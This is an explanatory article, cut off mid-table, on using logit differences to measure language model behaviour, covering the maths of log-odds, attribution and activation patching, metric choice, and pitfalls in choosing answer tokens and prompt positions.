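# Logit differences as measures of language model behaviour

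## What is a logit difference?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. To do this, it first computes a raw score for each piece, called a logit. A logit difference is the logit of one candidate answer minus the logit of another. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether an act was justified. At the point where the answer would begin, the researcher subtracts the logit for "No" from the logit for "Yes". A positive result means the model favours "Yes" over "No", and a negative result means it favours "No". The difference can also show a shift in the model's preference that is too small to change its written answer. Researchers have used logit differences, or closely related measures, to study grammar, factual recall and moral judgment.

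### Tokens, scores and probabilities

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or parts of words, often with a space attached (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). Most English words correspond to roughly one token each, but a 12-word German title used as an example in their textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, breaks into 27. "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space in front can be three different tokens, each with its own logit, so an experimenter has to find out which version fits the place where the answer comes. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, a study of multiple-choice questions, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) note that for some of their models the token for an answer such as "A" includes the preceding space.

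For any given text the model produces one logit for every token in its vocabulary, which commonly runs to tens of thousands of tokens or more. Logits can be positive or negative and need not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. With z(a) for the logit of token a, and S for the sum of exp(z(t)) over every token t in the vocabulary:

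p(a) = exp(z(a)) / S

Jurafsky and Martin work this through for the text "So long and thanks for", with a toy vocabulary of four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. A logit difference can be calculated before the program picks any token.

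### The log-odds identity

The sum S is the same for every token, so it drops out when one probability is divided by another:

p(Yes) / p(No) = exp(z(Yes) − z(No))

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives the identity on which everything else in this subject rests:

z(Yes) − z(No) = log( p(Yes) / p(No) )

A logit difference is the logarithm of the odds of one answer against the other. In the toy vocabulary, the logits of "all" and "the" differ by 0.3, so the ratio of their probabilities before rounding is exp(0.3), or 1.35. The log probability of a token is its logit minus log S, and log S cancels when one log probability is subtracted from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore treat the difference of two logits and the difference of two log probabilities as the same metric.

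The two-answer probability follows directly. It is the probability of "Yes" when only "Yes" and "No" count, that is, p(Yes) divided by p(Yes) + p(No). With d for the logit difference:

two-answer probability of Yes = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

The logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, converts a logit difference into the probability of the first answer when only the two answers are considered. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. Each additional unit multiplies the odds by e. The word "logit" comes from statistics, where it means the log-odds log(p / (1 − p)) of a probability p. The logit difference is the logit, in this sense, of the two-answer probability.

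A single logit means nothing by itself. Adding 1,000 to every logit in the vocabulary multiplies each exponential, and therefore their sum S, by exp(1,000), so every probability stays the same. Heimersheim and Nanda say that logits have an arbitrary baseline. A model with a logit of 18 for "Yes" could answer "Yes" almost always or almost never.

Multiplying all logits by the same number multiplies their differences by that number. Text generators often divide all logits by a setting called the temperature before softmax, so a temperature of 0.5 doubles every difference. A difference of 2 becomes 4, and the two-answer probability rises from 0.88 to 0.98, though the model itself has not changed. The figures below all assume a temperature of 1.

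### A worked example, and what the subtraction leaves out

Suppose a model's vocabulary contains only "Yes" and "No", with logits of 18 and 16. The logit difference is 2, so the odds of "Yes" are exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, and its probability is 0.88.

Adding a third token, such as "It" (the first word of "It depends on the circumstances"), does not change the logits of "Yes" and "No".

| Logit of the third token | Yes minus No | Two-answer probability of Yes | Full probability of Yes | Full probability of No | Off-list probability |
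|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (absent) | 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 18 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| 22 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.98 |

In the bottom row, the model would begin its answer with "Yes" about once in fifty tries, and the logit difference is still 2. The last column gives the off-list probability, the share that goes to all tokens other than the candidate answers. The logit difference does not show whether this share is 1 per cent or 98. The 2 is correct in every row as a comparison of "Yes" with "No", but it would be a mistake to report it as a finding about what the model will write. The same problem arises whenever researchers score a fixed list of words. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (2026), which has models choose among three case forms of a noun, acknowledges that such scoring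 may miss the token that the model ranks highest.

A related measure compares one answer with every other token in the vocabulary. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, used it to study Llama-2 chat models completing factual statements such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" while forbidden to use a certain word. Forbidding the right answer cut its odds, on average, by a factor of more than 1,000 compared with forbidding a wrong one, a drop of about 7 in log-odds. In the table above, this measure for "Yes" would fall from 2 in the first row to about −2 in the third, while the logit difference between the two answers stays the same. Both measures are called log-odds, so readers have to check which alternatives the answer is being compared with.

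### Base models and instruction-tuned models

The meaning of a logit difference depends on how the model learned to score tokens. Jurafsky and Martin describe four stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in enormous collections of text, which produces a base model. Instruction tuning then trains it on instructions paired with suitable responses. Preference alignment trains it toward responses that people, or another model, preferred over others. The last stage rewards correct solutions to reasoning problems. Here, "instruction-tuned model" means any model that has gone through one or more of the stages after pretraining.

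Logit differences can be computed for both base models and instruction-tuned models, since both produce logits. A base model's logits reflect how a document containing the prompt would continue, and a question in a document may be followed by an answer, another question or the rest of a story. An instruction-tuned model has also been trained on what a reply to such a question looks like. The same prompt can therefore yield very different logit differences in a base model and its tuned successor, and researchers compare the two to find out what the later training added.

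### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

Two hypothetical models, A and B, are asked whether an act was justified. One version of the prompt describes the act sympathetically and the other condemns it.

| | Logit of Yes | Logit of No | Yes minus No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, sympathetic framing | 18 | 16 | +2 |
| Model A, condemning framing | 17 | 20 | −3 |
| Model B, sympathetic framing | 9 | 4 | +5 |

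The logit difference belongs to one model and one prompt. For model A under the sympathetic framing it is +2.

The shift is the change in logit difference between two conditions. For model A, the move from the condemning to the sympathetic framing gives 2 − (−3) = +5, which multiplies the odds of "Yes" against "No" by about 148. A shift of +5 doesn't by itself mean that the model prefers "Yes", as a difference of +5 would. Here the preference does change from "No" to "Yes", but if the condemning framing had given −10, the same shift would have ended at −5, with "No" still far ahead. We also can't tell from the shift whether "Yes" gained or "No" lost, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the individual answers. Log probabilities are better for this than raw logits, because the arbitrary baseline of the logits may move between prompts.

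Raw logits for the same token are not directly comparable between models. Suppose model A gives "Yes" a logit of 18 and model B gives it 9. B still favours "Yes" over "No" more strongly, because its logit difference is +5 and A's is +2. The 9-point gap between the raw logits mixes a real difference between the models with an arbitrary one, and the two can't be separated from those logits alone. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that models often differ in their absolute logit scales, and give this as one reason for examining probabilities too. Logit differences can be compared between models because they are log-odds, and subtracting within each model removes its arbitrary baseline.

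*Decoded but Unused* (Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, on a hundred moral dilemmas. For each prompt, they subtracted the logit of "No" from the logit of "Yes". They then subtracted this difference under a condemning framing from the difference under a sympathetic one. The average shift was +12.18 in the tuned model and +0.04, indistinguishable from zero, in the base model. The tuned model's shift is very large, but it only moved the average logit difference from about −12 under the condemning framing to +0.10 under the sympathetic one, where the two answers were about evenly balanced on average.

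### From verb forms to verdicts

The practice of scoring two candidate words against each other began in studies of grammar. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) tested whether a neural network could learn which noun a verb agrees with. (LSTMs are a type of neural network that was standard before today's transformers.) After "The keys to the cabinet", the right verb is "are", although the nearest noun is singular. They counted a language model as correct if it gave "are" a higher probability than "is", which, by the identity above, means that the logit difference is positive.

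The models of the time did badly. The team's own language model chose the wrong form in 6.78 per cent of all cases, against 0.83 per cent for a network trained directly to tell singular from plural, and it did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A much larger Google model erred 28.5 per cent of the time when a single noun of the opposite number stood between subject and verb. Linzen and colleagues concluded that training a model to predict words was not enough to teach it agreement. Later work kept the method but contradicted this conclusion. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) reviews studies in which LSTMs trained only to predict the next word made verbs agree with their subjects with high accuracy in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian.

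In linguistics, a minimal pair is two sentences that differ only in the feature under study. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018) extended the comparison from single verbs to whole sentences, such as "The author laughs" and "The author laugh". *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) credits the 2016 study with pioneering the approach. By then there was a standard collection, BLiMP, with 1,000 pairs for each of 67 types of contrast.

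In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) give a formal argument for comparing pairs of sentences instead of asking whether a single sentence is probable. A sentence's probability depends on both its grammar and how likely people are to express its message. GPT-2, an early transformer model, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. Comparing two sentences with nearly the same message cancels out the effect of the message's probability. Critics object that people can judge a sentence on its own, and that a model with real knowledge of grammar should allow a single probability cut-off between good and bad sentences. Hu and colleagues reply that messages vary too much in probability to expect such a cut-off. I find no reason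 to doubt their reply about grammar, but it makes the whole method depend on how well the pair is matched.

 The match has to be close enough that only the feature under study differs.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) turned minimal pairs into yes-or-no questions about whether each sentence is "a good sentence of English". It compared the probability of "Yes" with that of "No" for each sentence, and also compared the log probability of "Yes" between the two sentences of a pair. "Yes" and "No" are not themselves a matched pair. One may be the more common word, or the more common reply to questions of this form, and that bias stays in the logit difference. The prompts therefore have to be matched instead. If the bias is equally strong under both prompts, it cancels in the shift in logit difference between them.

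Konrad and colleagues' moral dilemmas have this form, with two descriptions of one event in place of two sentences, but they have no agreed correct answer. In the grammatical example, "are" is correct after "The keys to the cabinet", so the sign of the difference shows whether the model succeeded. No comparable rule determines whether a disputed act was justified, so a shift between framings is evidence of sensitivity to the framing, but not necessarily of error.

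Other researchers have extended the design from judging to acting. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares the probability a model gives a rule-violating option when judging it with the probability it gives when choosing as the agent. Across 359 scenarios, the base version of OLMo-3 gave the violation 0.041 more probability when acting, and a gap remained after post-training. The size of this difference in logits depends on the starting probability. When there are two possible answers, a 0.04 rise in probability is a shift of 0.16 logits from 0.48 to 0.52, but 1.65 logits from 0.01 to 0.05.

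## Why measure logits rather than probabilities or answers?

The same rise in probability can correspond to a small or a large shift in logits, so measuring how much a model's output has changed requires choosing a scale. Researchers who study the internals of language models often choose the logit difference, mainly because the parts of a model add to its logits, so they can work out each part's share of the difference. Probabilities also barely change once they are close to 0 or 1. But a logit difference can rise for the wrong reasons, and it can rise a lot without changing any of the model's answers.

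### How a model adds up its logits

Today's language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers), called its embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running total, called the residual stream, as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. It may have hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The layers add to it through attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and MLPs, which are blocks of artificial neurons that process each token's vector separately.

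After the last layer, the model rescales the total and compares it with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. This step is the unembedding. A token's logit is the dot product of the final vector and the token's stored vector: the model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. With r for the rescaled final vector, and u(Yes) and u(No) for the stored vectors:

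z(Yes) − z(No) = r · u(Yes) − r · u(No) = r · (u(Yes) − u(No))

The final vector has thousands of dimensions, but the logit difference depends only on its component along one direction, u(Yes) − u(No). Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) point out in *Surrogate Fidelity* that the log-odds of Yes against No, which equal the logit difference, are exactly linear in the final vector, while the log probability of a single token is not. Because the final vector is a sum of the outputs of the model's components, the logit difference is also a sum, with one term for each of them. Calculating these terms is called direct logit attribution.

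Suppose the vectors had only two numbers each, with (1, 2) stored for "Yes" and (1, −1) for "No". The direction that matters is then (0, 3). Leaving out the rescaling, the sum might look like this:

| Component | Output | Added to "Yes" | Added to "No" | Added to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention head A | (4, 1) | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Attention head B | (0, −0.5) | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
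| MLP | (−2, 0.5) | −1 | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | (3, 1) | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Head A raises both logits, but it affects the logit difference only by how much more it raises "Yes" than "No". The MLP lowers both, but it lowers "No" by more, so it also shifts the difference towards "Yes".

### What the final normalisation changes

The rescaling before the unembedding, called normalisation, divides the final vector by a measure of its overall size. For any one run, the split into shares stays exact because every share has the same divisor. But a component's share does not exactly give the effect of removing it, because removal also changes the divisor. If another component in the example added (27, 0), it would favour neither answer but would make the total much longer, reducing the difference after normalisation from 1.34 to 0.14.

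How much normalisation matters seems to depend on the model and the experiment. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the share of a logit attributed to each attention head in GPT-2 Small with the change in that logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final total. The attributions were off by 49 per cent of the average size of the true effect. When they retrained the model to use a fixed divisor for normalisation, the error fell to zero. They measured the logits of single tokens, so the error for logit differences may be larger or smaller. Chlenski and colleagues removed sentences from prompts rather than removing attention heads, and found only small effects through the normalisation.

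Some neurons appear to work mainly through the divisor. Baroni and colleagues examined three "confidence neurons" in GPT-2 Medium. These neurons shift all logits by about the same amount, so they should have no direct effect on any probability. Disabling them made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect on the version with a fixed divisor.

### The last component to add something may not be its source

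Gao and Gao (2026) applied direct attribution to Qwen3-4B, an open model, in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. Each prompt gave a dozen sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" after pleasant events and "bar" after complaints, then a new sentence to label. The correct label's logit was higher than the other label's by 0.68 on average. Attention heads in the last six layers contributed 0.66 of this difference, heads in layers 21 to 29 contributed 0.14, and the late MLPs reduced it by 0.11. The contributions of all the components added up to within 0.045 of the model's actual logit difference on average.

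This agreement confirms the arithmetic but reveals little about how the model finds the label because, as Gao and Gao note, the sum is an accounting identity that would hold whatever the explanation. Direct attribution credits whichever component added the final amount, even if that component only passed on what an earlier one had found. When Gao and Gao swapped one of the example sentences for a sentence of the other class, direct attribution assigned about a quarter of the resulting change to the heads in layers 21 to 29. When they instead replaced the outputs of twenty of these heads and let the rest of the model respond, those twenty accounted for about 60 per cent of the change.

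*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes how such gaps arise. A later attention head may amplify or cancel what an earlier one added, and if it cancels it, the attributed share can have the wrong sign. A later MLP may turn an output that points nowhere near the answer into one that points towards it, so direct attribution misses the earlier component altogether. Wiegreffe and colleagues saw a similar delay in Olmo 7B Instruct when it answered multiple-choice questions. Layer 24 had the decisive effect on which letter the model chose, but the letter's score rose most at layers 26 and 29.

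### Patching and steering

To find sources, researchers change something inside the model and measure the result. The most common method is activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its internal activity.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
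3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one component with the saved output from the clean run.

If the model now leans towards "Paris", the component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The usual score is the recovery ratio, where LD is the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome":

recovery ratio = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

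Suppose the difference is +7 in the clean run, −7 in the corrupted run and −3.5 after the patch. The ratio is 3.5 / 14, or 0.25. A ratio of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the full difference. The ratio can also fall below 0 or rise above 1. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) uses the same ratio for answers that run over several tokens, with the log probability of each whole answer in place of a single logit.

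The ratio becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted runs hardly differ, because the denominator is then close to zero. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) filters out such pairs, which removed 27 of 256 in one test. Papers also use different denominators, so their scores may not be directly comparable. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) divides the change by the clean difference alone. On that scale, a patch that gives the two answers equal logits scores 100 per cent, while its recovery ratio in the example above would be 0.5.

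The direction of copying also matters. Copying clean activity into a corrupted run tests whether that activity is enough to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activity into a clean run tests whether the clean activity is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give different results. If an answer needs two components together, restoring only one doesn't restore the answer, but corrupting either one breaks it. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one restores the answer, and corrupting only one doesn't break it.

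Steering adds to the model's internal activity instead of replacing part of it. A researcher adds a fixed vector, called a steering vector, usually to the residual stream, to change the output in a chosen way. Gao and Gao found a direction that signals that some label has already appeared twice in the prompt. Adding it at the strength the model itself uses raised the correct label's lead by 0.53 in SmolLM3-3B and by 0.64 in Llama-3.2-3B. They compare their steering vectors with random vectors of the same length, since any large enough push may change the output somehow. A shift in one logit difference is not enough to show that steering has changed a model's behaviour.

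### The same change on four scales

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and an intervention raises the probability of the right one from 99 per cent to 99.9999 per cent. That is a rise of about one percentage point, which would barely show on a chart of probabilities. But the odds go from 99 to 1 to about a million to 1, so the logit difference rises by 9.2. A rise of the same size could have taken the probability of the right answer from 1 per cent to 99 per cent.

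| Probability of the right answer | Shift in logit difference | Change in its log probability | Change in probability | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% to 1% | 9.2 | 9.2 | 1 point | stays wrong |
| 1% to 99% | 9.2 | 4.6 | 98 points | becomes right |
| 99% to 99.9999% | 9.2 | 0.01 | 1 point | stays right |

Probabilities flatten near 0 and 1, which is called saturation. Log probability saturates only near a probability of 1, so it would change noticeably in the first row but hardly at all in the last. Accuracy, the share of questions on which the top answer is right, changes only when the right answer overtakes the others.

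Measuring probabilities can badly distort the results of an experiment on components. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A component that always adds 2 to the logit difference would therefore look minor on one prompt and decisive on another if it were scored by probability. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) proposes a way to divide a probability exactly among the layers, by following it from one layer to the next. However, this method ignores how a layer's output affects the layers above, which is often what an experimenter wants to know.

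An answer changes only when the lead crosses a threshold, so counting changed answers can also miss components that affect the lead without changing the answer. In Gao and Gao's study no single head directly added more than 0.2 to the lead, so a lead of 1.3 needed at least seven heads. Counting changed answers could miss all of them, or credit whichever one happened to move the lead across the threshold. Makelov and colleagues give an example from GPT-2 Small, which had to finish sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then gives something to someone, where the right ending is "Mary". One patch reduced the model's lead for the right name by 46.7 per cent on average, but changed only 4.2 per cent of the answers. They argue that such a patch still matters, because three components with the same effect would reliably change the answer.

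*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models distinguish living from non-living things, compared several measures over sets of words. It chose the average logit difference, partly because the probability scores clustered together.

### A finding that depended on the metric

Before 2023, researchers had no agreed measure for patching experiments. Some used the probability of the right answer and others used the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda tested whether the choice mattered. One of their cases was a well-known 2022 claim by Meng and colleagues that models retrieve facts in their middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject (the end of "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in").

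Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, five neighbouring layers at a time, on 145 pairs of factual prompts. They corrupted the prompts either by swapping in another subject or by adding random noise to the subject's embeddings. They then summed the patching effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided this by the same sum for the middle subject tokens. A ratio above 1 means that the last token matters more.

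| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The model and the patches were the same in both columns. With a swapped subject, the last token looks more than four times as important as the middle ones when measured by probability, but only slightly more important when measured by logit difference. With random noise, the last token looks less important than the middle ones by logit difference. One likely reason the measures disagree is that probability exaggerates effects near a threshold, which makes charts of patching results look sharper than they should. But we can't tell from the table which column is right, since nobody knows independently where GPT-2 XL retrieves its facts. The noise condition is also a weaker test of the logit difference, because a noisy prompt has no natural wrong answer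 and Zhang and Nanda had to use the one from the swapped prompt.

Zhang and Nanda's stronger argument for the logit difference concerns components that work against the right answer. Earlier research on the task with Mary and John had found two such attention heads. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching a head had to lower the probability by at least 0.027 for the head to count as detected. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, so only the logit difference detected that head. With a harsher corruption, which cut the probability of the right name to 0.0005, the logit difference still detected both heads, while the probability measure detected neither.

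Zhang and Nanda also considered a head that raises the logits of all names. Such a head helps the model produce a name at all but doesn't help it choose between Mary and John, and subtracting one name's logit from the other's removes the head's effect. Zhang and Nanda recommended the logit difference, as did Heimersheim and Nanda a year later. Neel Nanda co-wrote both papers, so the recommendations are not independent.

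### When a rising difference misleads

A logit difference rises whenever the right answer becomes more likely relative to the wrong one, even if both become less likely. It can therefore be seriously misleading when a patch damages the model. Suppose a corrupted prompt gives "Rome" a probability of 0.90 and "Paris" 0.01, and the clean prompt gives the reverse. The logit difference in favour of "Paris" is −4.5 in the corrupted run and +4.5 in the clean run. Now suppose a patch damages the model so badly that all 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary become equally likely. The logit difference is then 0 and the recovery ratio is 0.5, so the patch appears to have half restored the right answer.

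In this case the probability of "Paris" fell from 0.01 to 0.00002, so checking it would have exposed the error. Heimersheim and Nanda give the same warning, which is another reason for their advice to look at the individual answers. They also recommend calculating several measures for every experiment, because this takes little compute compared with running the model. Where the measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most. I would make an exception when the log probabilities of both answers have collapsed, because the logit difference then doesn't distinguish recovery from damage. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports the logit difference together with the log probability of each answer, so readers can check for this.

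The check is equally useful for verdicts. If a model favours "No" over "Yes" by 12 logits, any intervention that garbles its output is likely to bring the difference closer to zero, which looks like a large shift towards "Yes".

A question with more than two options has several wrong answers, so there is no single logit to subtract from the right answer's. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures the change in the right answer's logit relative to the change in the average logit of all four options. A component therefore scores higher if it lowers the wrong answers' logits, but the score doesn't show which of the four logits changed.

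Makelov and colleagues found an error in their own example that checking the individual answers would not have caught. Patching a single direction inside one MLP cut the lead by 46.7 per cent, but replacing the output of the whole MLP increased it by 8 per cent. The single-direction patch had opened a pathway that the model does not normally use.

Makelov and colleagues explain the effect with a tiny network that turns an input x into three internal values (x, 0, x) and outputs the third value plus twice the second. The output always equals x. The first value has no effect on it, and the second is always 0. Suppose a run with x = 1 is patched from a run with x = 3, along an equal mix of the first two values. The internal values become (2, 1, 1) and the output becomes 3, because the patch carries the variation in the first value over to the second, which never varies in normal use. This makes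 it look as if the patch had found where the network stores x. Measuring accuracy would not reveal the mistake, because the output really does change. They found that patches to the residual stream are less prone to this illusion than patches inside an MLP.

### What probabilities still show

Wiegreffe and colleagues report both logits and probabilities, because probabilities show how the answers rank against the rest of the vocabulary. This rank determines what a model writes when it always picks the most likely token. Probabilities also help to distinguish a change specific to the chosen answers from one that affects every token equally. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports the logit difference alongside the difference between the two answers' probabilities, which always lies between −1 and 1 and approaches 0 when both answers become unlikely.

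On Zhang and Nanda's factual prompts, GPT-2 XL favoured the right answer over the wrong one by 6.85 logits on average, which corresponds to odds of about 940 to 1. Yet it gave the right answer an average probability of only 49 per cent. The wrong answer can account for very little of the rest, so on a typical prompt a large share must have gone to other tokens, which the logit difference leaves out.

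## How is an experiment with logit differences designed and analysed?

Before taking any measurements, a researcher decides which tokens count as each answer and where in the text to measure the logits. A mistake in either choice can produce numbers that look normal but have little to do with the question. The researcher then runs every item in every condition and calculates how much each item's logit difference changes between conditions.

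### Which tokens count as an answer

Because "Yes" and "yes" are separate tokens, Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, a study of moral questions about rules and about outcomes, compared two sets of tokens. One held "Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes", and the other held "Unacceptable", "unacceptable", "No" and "no". The measure adds up the probabilities within each set and then takes the logarithms:

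D = log( sum of p(t) over the first set ) − log( sum of p(t) over the second set )

When each set contains one token, this is the ordinary logit difference. In *RBCorr*, a paper mainly about correcting for response bias, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) use the same method to combine the tokens for "Yes" with and without a leading space.

When an answer can be written in several ways, the probabilities of its variants have to be added before taking logs. If a model gives "Yes" 0.30, "yes" 0.10, "No" 0.20 and "no" 0.0001, the sums are 0.40 and 0.2001, so the odds are about 2 to 1 in favour of yes and D is 0.69. Averaging the log probabilities for each answer would give a difference of 3.66, or odds of 39 to 1, only because this model hardly ever writes "no" in lower case.

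Every variant in one set should have a counterpart in the other. Long words need extra care because a tokeniser may split "Unacceptable" after "Un", which could also start "Unfortunately".

Results can depend on whether the scored token includes a leading space. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions in two ways. One prompt ended with "Answer:" and a space, and the scored token was the letter alone. The other ended at the colon, and the scored token was the space and letter together. The second method raised accuracy by up to 11 per cent and changed the top model on MMLU, a standard benchmark, from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to Qwen 2.5 72B. But the right token depends on what comes just before it. In the chat format of the Qwen3 models, the reply follows a new line, so the bare letter is the natural choice.

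### Where to read

Instruction-tuned models expect a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows where the user's message ends and the reply begins. The researcher puts the prompt into the template and reads the logits at the first position of the reply. A base model has no chat template, so its prompt should end where an answer would come next, for example after "Answer:". If a model reasons before it answers, the researcher also has to choose whether to read the logits before or after the reasoning.

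The first word of a reply is not always the answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two such cases. A model may open with "I believe the answer is A", where the letter comes after the first word, or it may open with "A" as an ordinary article, which looks like a choice of option A.

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a more drastic failure. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked how many of a hundred readers would get the question right, and allowed only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 as a reply. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave "A" a probability of almost 1 and the five numbers a combined probability of about five trillionths. The model was about to answer the quoted question first and give its forecast afterwards.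 Comparing only the probabilities of the five numbers would still have produced a forecast.

Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than guessing. Guo and colleagues measured how often a question that the reader got right received a higher forecast than one the reader got wrong, and the result was 0.49, where guessing would give 0.5. They then began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", followed by a space, and read the next token instead. This prefilling raised the score to 0.62. In all nine models they tested with this prompt, it also raised the median total probability of the five numbers from below a half to above it. The Qwen3 forecasts were still poor, with a slightly larger squared error than a constant forecast of 50 per cent.

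Chat templates and tokenisers caused other failures in the same experiments. The templates for Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B left out a final space, so the most likely next token was often the space itself. In Phi-3, all five numbers began with the same token, so the first token did not distinguish them. Researchers can find such problems by tokenising each answer as a continuation of the actual prompt, since tokenising it alone can give a different result.

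### Checking the off-list probability

All these failures leave the candidates with little probability or make them indistinguishable. So the researcher should add up the candidates' probabilities, check which token is most likely overall, and have the model generate a few words to see how it would answer. The limits used for the candidates' total probability are conventions: Guo and colleagues flag an experiment if the total is below 0.5 on the median item, while *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) uses a stricter limit of 0.90.

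The difference can be informative even when the total is low. Guo and colleagues also examined lm-polygraph, a software package that prompts a model to say whether its own answer is true. On trivia questions, "True" and "False" together had a median probability below one in ten million in the three Qwen3 models. Yet comparing the two separated the models' right answers from their wrong ones with a score of 0.86, on the same scale as before. They could check this because trivia questions have known answers. A low total is a more serious problem for disputed moral questions, because there are no known answers to check against.

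Experimenters should check the combined probability of the two answer tokens separately in each condition. If a sympathetic framing makes the model open with "Yes" and a condemning one makes it open with "This", the logit difference between "Yes" and "No" describes the likely reply only under the sympathetic framing.

The same check can catch a broken model. Konrad and colleagues warn in *Decoded but Unused* that the usual way of loading Gemma-3-4B can silently give it random output weights. "Yes" and "No" would then normally have almost no probability, because the vocabulary has 262,144 tokens. Someone who looked only at the logit difference might report that framing had no effect.

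### Answers of several tokens

The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each calculated given the tokens before it. The answer's log probability is therefore a sum, and subtracting one answer's sum from another's gives the log-odds between them. Numbers often require this calculation. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* multiplies the probability of "2" by the probability that "3" follows it to get the probability of "23", and counts "2" as a complete answer only if the model would stop there.

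Every extra token lowers the sum, so it can favour short answers, as Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, point out. A common remedy is to divide by length. Suppose "wrong" is one token with a log probability of −3.0, and "permissible" is two tokens with −3.4 and −0.2:

| Score | "wrong" | "permissible" | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −3.0 | −3.6 | "wrong" |
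| Average per token | −3.0 | −1.8 | "permissible" |
| Average per character | −0.60 | −0.33 | "permissible" |

Dividing the summed log-probability by the number of tokens reverses the result, and it can easily overcorrect. The end of a word is often nearly certain given its beginning, so a second token hardly lowers the sum but still increases the divisor. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports that, after the early stages of training, the average always favoured a two-token singular verb over its one-token plural, whichever was correct.

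Another method subtracts the answer's log probability without the question, to correct for answers that are common anyway. Qian and colleagues compared the methods on 26 small models during training, and dividing by the number of characters did only slightly better than the others. They judged the methods by how clearly the scores tracked training, not by how well they measured a model's leaning. After either correction, the scores are no longer true log probabilities, so their difference is no longer a log-odds. Published results may use corrected or uncorrected scores. The LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used testing program, reports accuracy from plain sums as "acc" and from sums divided by length in bytes as "acc_norm", as *Evalita-LLM* (2025) explains.

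An experiment on framing needs these corrections less, because it scores the same two answers in both conditions, and any advantage one answer has equally in both cancels out of the shift. The plain sum is then the better choice, and using single-token answers is better still.

### Comparing each item with itself

In a paired design, each item appears in every condition. Here are six invented dilemmas, with the logit difference between "Yes" and "No" under two framings:

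| Item | Sympathetic | Condemning | Shift |
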